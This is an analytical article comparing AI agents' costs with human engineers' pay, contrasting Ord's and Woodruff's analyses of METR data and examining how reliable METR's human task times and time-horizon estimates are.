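A human software engineer cost at least $120 per hour on the chart. The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Hourly costs rose steeply as models approached their longest horizons:

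| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13, for 45-minute tasks | $120, for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, for 1.5-hour tasks |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task is less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much.

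Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord took this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind the time-horizon trend.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the analysis. METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. At a fifth of the estimate, o3's $350 would become $70, well below the engineer's $120. Some models gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, so their curves look flat even while the agent is making progress. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord described the result more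 cautiously, as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised another problem in February 2026. METR drew the curves by applying smaller budgets to long runs after the runs had finished. This probably overstates what short horizons cost, because the agents weren't working to those budgets. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best performance available at each price.

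Greenblatt also argued that the rising cost of AI agents is a concern only if it rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same work. Hiring an engineer for eight hours also costs eight times as much as hiring one for an hour. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from agents doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, with exceptions such as the olympiad gold medals. The curves in Redwood Research's charts can't confirm this, because they were invented to illustrate the argument.

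Ord replied that a newer model can be cheaper than an older one at every horizon both can reach and still have a higher hourly cost at its own longest horizon. Suppose the older model reaches one hour for $5, while the newer one reaches one hour for $2 and four hours for $40. The newer model is cheaper for one-hour tasks, but its hourly cost at its longest horizon is $10, compared with $5 for the older model.

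### Woodruff's reply

In a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, Woodruff tested the question on METR's public data and reached the opposite conclusion from Ord. Woodruff used the cost ratio, which is the agent's cost divided by the person's, and counted only successful runs.

Woodruff calculated each model's median cost ratio on the tasks it had solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. The median was about 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Wider and narrower ranges of task length gave the same trend. Among the tasks a given model solved, longer ones also did not have higher cost ratios.

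Woodruff then calculated an "affordable" time horizon. This is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a set fraction of the human cost. The calculation multiplies two probabilities, each of which varies with task length:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success is affordable.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 70% of those successes are cheap enough. The chance of an affordable success is then 56%. If the model solves 60% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes are cheap enough, the chance is 48%. The affordable horizon, the task length at which this chance is 50%, is therefore a little under two hours.

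Affordable horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap on spending and with caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost. If human work costs $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour a person would need. That cap removed some models from the trend, but enough recent models met it to keep the doubling time about the same.

Woodruff mainly objects that Ord's budget and horizon refer to different tasks. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on Ord's method it needs a budget of $10 or more to reach a horizon in that range. METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, so when a bigger budget lets GPT-5 solve some tasks of 4 to 16 hours, those successes raise the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. Ord's method then divides the budget needed for those long tasks by the 50% horizon, which is shorter. Woodruff calculates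 that the resulting hourly costs are 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near each model's horizon.

The mismatch in task length explains only part of the gap, since $10 for a four-hour task is $2.50 per hour and $1.29 for a 1.5-hour task is $0.86 per hour. Much of the remaining difference comes from comparing Ord's budget with Woodruff's median. Some successes are expensive, so a buyer who wants the model's full success rate must be prepared to spend an amount closer to Ord's figure, but most runs will cost much less, and Woodruff's figure is closer to that usual cost.

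### How far to trust the 3%

The 3% leaves out failed runs, which a buyer also pays for. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails once for every success, so if failures cost the same as successes, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost. But agents often spend much more on failures. If a failure cost 6.6 times as much as a success, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 3% would become about 23%.

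Woodruff repeated the analysis with failures included. The medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but most other models changed little and there was still no upward trend. A median also doesn't show whether a few very expensive runs make up much of the total cost.

This problem affects the affordable horizon less. If a company stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost, a failed run can't cost more than that. At a 50% success rate, the company needs two runs per success on average, so it pays at most 2/32 of the human cost, or about 6%, for each success.

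The cost estimates are rough because METR's data includes only a total number of tokens for most runs. Woodruff multiplied that total by the average of the model's prices for reading and writing tokens, which assumes equal amounts of each and ignores discounts for cached text. Coding agents usually read far more than they write, so the true costs could be much lower. Woodruff checked the method against a few tasks with recorded costs and found it reasonably accurate.

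METR also ran different models in different harnesses, which can change costs severalfold. This could hide a rising trend only if the harnesses had become much cheaper to run over the same period. That is possible, but anyone who could use the newer harness would also save money.

Selection is a harder problem, because at any given length agents may solve mainly the cheap tasks, which leaves the expensive ones out of the calculation. That would make 3% too low an estimate for all work of that length. The flat trend is more believable than the 3%, because Woodruff compares each model at the length where it succeeds about half the time, so selection should affect each model to a similar degree.

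Checking could easily cost more than the agent. METR's tasks have automatic graders, but in GDPval a review cost about 24% of the human price. If an agent's attempts cost 3% each, half of them succeeded and a person had to review every one, the cost per success would be

(3% + 24%) ÷ 0.5 = 54%

of the human cost. Nearly all of that is the reviewer's pay.

Ord commented on a draft of Woodruff's post, but that doesn't mean he agreed with it. In an earlier discussion with Tremlett, Ord said that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending, since the test doesn't account for cost. Rising horizons alone therefore can't show that he was wrong. Woodruff's results with a spending cap are better evidence, because the cap prevents a model from doing better by spending a larger share of the human cost.

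### Caps that grow with the task

Woodruff found that tight caps barely slow the trend, but AISI found that its low cap made progress look much slower. These results probably don't conflict, because the caps work differently. AISI allows the same number of tokens for every task, while Woodruff sets the cap as a share of the human cost, so a task that takes a person ten times as long gets ten times the budget.

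AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each. At the same price per token, 2.5 million tokens would cost at most $3. The table compares these limits with Woodruff's tightest cap, assuming a human wage of $120 an hour.

| Task length | Human cost | 1/32 of human cost | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $20 | $0.63 | $3 | $60 |
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.75 | $3 | $60 |
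| 4 hours | $480 | $15 | $3 | $60 |
| 12 hours | $1,440 | $45 | $3 | $60 |

On a one-hour task, AISI's lower cap is about as strict as Woodruff's. On a 12-hour task, it is 15 times stricter than Woodruff's, at about 0.2% of the human cost. AISI's higher cap, which gave it the steeper trend, is still only about 4% of the human cost of a 12-hour task.

The tokens a task needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, or a little more slowly, so a cap set as a share of human cost doesn't become tighter on longer tasks the way a fixed cap does.

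This explanation is an inference, because Woodruff studied METR's tasks and AISI studied hacking. Capping spending on each task in AISI's records at a fixed share of the task's human cost would test it directly. If the explanation is right, an evaluator could use the same kind of cap to keep a test cheap without making the trend look flatter. Some tasks would still need an unusually large budget for their length, and a safety institute using the cap would miss an agent's ability to complete them.

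### Old abilities get cheaper, new ones stay expensive

Ord and Woodruff both looked at the newest models at each date, but buyers can also wait. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given score falls. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, and fitted the equation

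log(price) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × time,

with the score on a logistic scale. The coefficient *c* gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. The table covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME mathematics problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
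| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The result for software repairs, the only agent benchmark of the three, is too uncertain to be much use, since its interval includes a price rise. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To separate out these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download, which companies have to sell close to cost. For these models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year from better models and software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with an older estimate from image recognition,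 where the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly estimates that costs fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million written tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so real work may be getting cheaper more slowly.

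Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on the three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computing falls tenfold but the next record score needs 100 times as much computing, that score costs ten times as much as the last record.

This evidence somewhat supports Ord's argument. The questions in a fixed benchmark don't get longer, and a person would charge about the same to answer them each year. So on these tests, the best model's cost has risen as a share of human cost, and Greenblatt's point about larger tasks can't fully explain the rise. But the share started very low. One pass through GPQA-Diamond cost a median of 8 cents for models that had been on the frontier of price and score, though record-setting models could cost much more.

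It is less clear how much of the progress came from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models on the frontier of price and score, GPQA-Diamond scores rose about half as fast once they adjusted for price. The adjustment made no difference when they used only the seven models that had set a new record. Price had a smaller effect on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, an agent that costs more than a person may soon cost less. Ord's figure of $350 per hour for o3 is 2.9 times the engineer's $120. At that rate, the same ability would match the human price in about six to eight months. Ord's lag would keep growing only if each new ability started out more expensive, relative to people, than the one before.

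Falling prices also strengthen the case for testing at budgets that few users can afford today. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that the price of a given score falls 9- to 900-fold a year, and warns that abilities which cost millions of dollars to evaluate thoroughly will soon be cheap for many people to use. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI give lower estimates, but even if prices fall only 5- to 10-fold a year, the work in the $2,600 MirrorCode run would cost $260 to $520 after one year.

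## How reliable the human times are

Comparing an agent's cost with a person's requires knowing how long the person would take. If METR lists a task at four hours but a good engineer needs two, the agent's cost as a fraction of the human cost is twice as high as it looks. Time horizons depend on the same figures, because METR uses human time to measure difficulty. The figures come from a few contractors per task, and most of the longest tasks have only an estimate.

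### How METR times people

METR's contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four human attempts. The program that grades the agents also grades the people, and METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

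The human times depend on which average is used. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) says that ordinary means would make its averages about 25% longer. The geometric mean is a sensible measure of difficulty because it stops one slow person from dominating. But a company that pays by the hour pays for the slow people too, so the ordinary mean is better for comparing costs.

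Leaving out failures also shortens the times. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after 2 and 4.5 hours, and two give up, after 6 and 8 hours. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 3 hours. Even if the two who gave up had been about to finish, the geometric mean of all four times would be 4.6 hours. A time cap has a similar effect. If the evaluator stops everyone at eight hours, only people who finish within that time count, and the average can never exceed eight hours.

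METR left failed attempts out of its human times because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This justifies excluding someone who misread the instructions, but not someone who worked steadily for eight hours without finishing. METR acknowledges that its times would be longer if it treated failed attempts as lower bounds on how long a task takes.

Some of those failures may reflect motivation more than ability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it succeeds more often than METR's contractors did. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. METR plays down its data on human success rates because the contractors had little incentive to complete long tasks. The objection is strong because people with better incentives would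 give up less often, so a model would have to do better on long tasks to beat them.

### Newcomers and maintainers

METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because its contractors know much less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. It compares the contractors to new hires or freelancers. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where they also compared contractors with the people who maintain a project's code. The contractors took several times as long to fix the same problems.

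If contractors took five times as long as maintainers, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work, and Woodruff's 3% ratio of agent cost to human cost would become 15% at the same wage. Contractors are the fairer comparison for measuring ability because they, like an agent, start without any background in the code. But a company deciding whether to give a job to an agent or to the engineer who wrote the code needs to know how long that engineer would take.

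AI tools also change how long people take, as METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 showed. If evaluators let people use the latest model, the same task would take them less time with each release, and nobody could use it to compare models from different years. Forbidding AI avoids this problem, but many programmers no longer want to work without it.

### Why the longest tasks have estimated times

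Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Four attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million, and METR would have to pay for failed attempts even though its method can't use their times. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

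Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to a progress report from METR (2026). After METR expanded the set in January, the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

The human times for shorter tasks are much more reliable because a smaller share of them are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks, or about 66. If 26 of those are long tasks, METR estimated the times for 84% of the long tasks and only about 20% of the others.

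The newest models solve nearly all the short tasks, so their horizons depend mostly on the long ones. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### METR's November 2026 update

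METR responded with a harder set of tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

The added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but those times are again estimates. If the estimates are too high, so are the horizons. METR had also acknowledged in January that changing its tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them slightly changes what the horizon measures. Some of the difference between horizons from the old and new sets may therefore come from the change in tasks.

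Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with people. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR tested. This kind of comparison doesn't require an estimate of how long a task takes, but the result can depend on how much time each side gets, as RE-Bench showed.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this weakness with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. This training works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure applies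 only to tasks with checkable answers.

### What errors in the human times change

METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran it with the uncertainty included.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |
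| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version.

The figure in the first row is small because random errors partly cancel. If people's times typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.3, the average of four people's times could easily be off by a factor of about 1.5. But some tasks will look too long and others too short, so across a couple of hundred tasks the effect on a model's horizon is modest. An error in the same direction on every task doesn't cancel. If an error of the size in the last row affected METR's new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

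If the human times for all tasks are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are 1 hour and 8 hours, which is also three doublings.

The doubling time changes if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to check. If the people on long tasks worked twice as fast as those on short ones, a typical contractor would need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks but still 2 hours for the 2-hour tasks. The horizon would then have doubled every three months that year instead of every four, so METR's trend would be too slow.

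Errors in the estimated times could make progress look faster or slower than it is. It would look faster if experts overestimated the length of long tasks by more than that of short ones, which is the more worrying possibility because METR estimated the times for so many of its long tasks. The finding that doubling times barely move is good evidence against many simpler errors, but it doesn't rule out this one.

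### Whether twice as long means equally harder

METR's formula assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. In simplified form, their method uses

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *d*),

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, *a* is the model's ability, *b* sets how steeply success falls off and *d* is the human time. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for a model. In METR's version *f* is a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend to fit the results.

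They found that *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore barely harder for a model than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

The bent curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. It mostly changes the horizons of models from around the time of GPT-4. The estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) had thought it relatively unlikely that separating difficulty from human time would move any estimates outside those intervals. The old and new curves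 are nearly the same for the strongest models, so this problem casts little doubt on their horizons.

Longer tasks could again make the time horizon very sensitive to small improvements in a model. METR's earlier data stopped at about 30 hours, and difficulty may rise more slowly or more steeply beyond that. If a 400-hour project were hardly more difficult for a model than a 40-hour one, a small improvement could multiply the horizon by ten.

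In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four statistical models to METR's data. All four fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. The human times are good enough to show that language models have improved quickly, but they don't help much in predicting when one will first be able to do a month of work.

### What a horizon says about speed, cost and jobs

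Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that posts sharing METR's chart often suggest AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR warns against reading the chart this way.

A model's time horizon doesn't measure how fast it works. Agents usually work faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, look fewer things up and often write code in one go. METR doesn't publish exact times for agents because they vary with the harness and with the company that runs the model. A horizon doesn't measure cost either, so two models with the same horizon can have very different cost ratios.

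A model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people 27 hours, so a company can't necessarily hand over every shorter job. METR says that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 98% chance is odds of 49 to 1. If halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, the model reaches 98% only on tasks at most a 49th as long as its 50% horizon, or about 33 minutes. The true figure depends on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR doesn't report horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more tasks, all very short.

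Trying again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retries therefore add little for a buyer who can't tell in advance which tasks a model always solves, but a buyer who can tell can rely on the model much more than the horizon implies.

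Unlike most work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions, don't depend on earlier conversations and mostly have automatic graders. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing software repairs made by recent agents. An agent can therefore complete a task by METR's rules and still leave work for someone else.

Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't halve the time people spend fixing its failures. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure would take a person longer to fix. For example, ten interventions of 6 minutes each and five of 12 minutes each both take an hour.

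*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes, according to Naam.

Familiarity with the code could explain part of the gap. If OpenAI's internal figure measures tasks by how long its own staff would take, and they work five times as fast as METR's contractors, OpenAI's gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 7-fold. Messier work could explain much of the rest. The ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from an index of scores on many tests instead of running the models on METR's tasks. But a gap this large is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as hours of a company's own work.

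### Standards for human times

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any test that converts a model's ability into human time or another outside unit:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work?
2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability describe the results well?
3. Does the human time mean the same thing on every task, and did the evaluators measure it well?
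4. Does it predict which tasks models will solve?
5. Does the same increase in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

They assume the answers to the first three questions are yes and test only the last two. METR's software tasks do well on prediction overall, but the answer to the last question is no between 2 and 30 minutes. METR does only moderately well on the third question because it combines measured times with estimates. Its account of how tidy its tasks are suggests the answer to the first question is no for most jobs.

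Human time may not predict models' success in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found only a weak connection between the two on tasks about understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Evaluators may need a different measure of difficulty for such work.

Some newer tests don't time anyone. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, two annotators estimated how long each task would take by choosing a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours. XLANG Lab then took the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints. The midpoint of "2 to 5 hours" is 3.5 hours, so the time could be off by more than 40% even if the range is right. The benchmark's median time of 1.6 hours comes from these estimates.

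The estimates still separate easy tasks from hard ones. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks estimated to take people under 45 minutes and none of the 17 longest. The estimates are good enough for sorting tasks by length, but a cost ratio calculated from them could easily be wrong by half.

Evaluators could make human times much more useful with little extra work by publishing a record of every attempt, including how long the person worked, how well they knew the material and whether they finished. Readers could then choose the average that suits their purpose, and researchers could check whether more skilled people had worked on the harder tasks.
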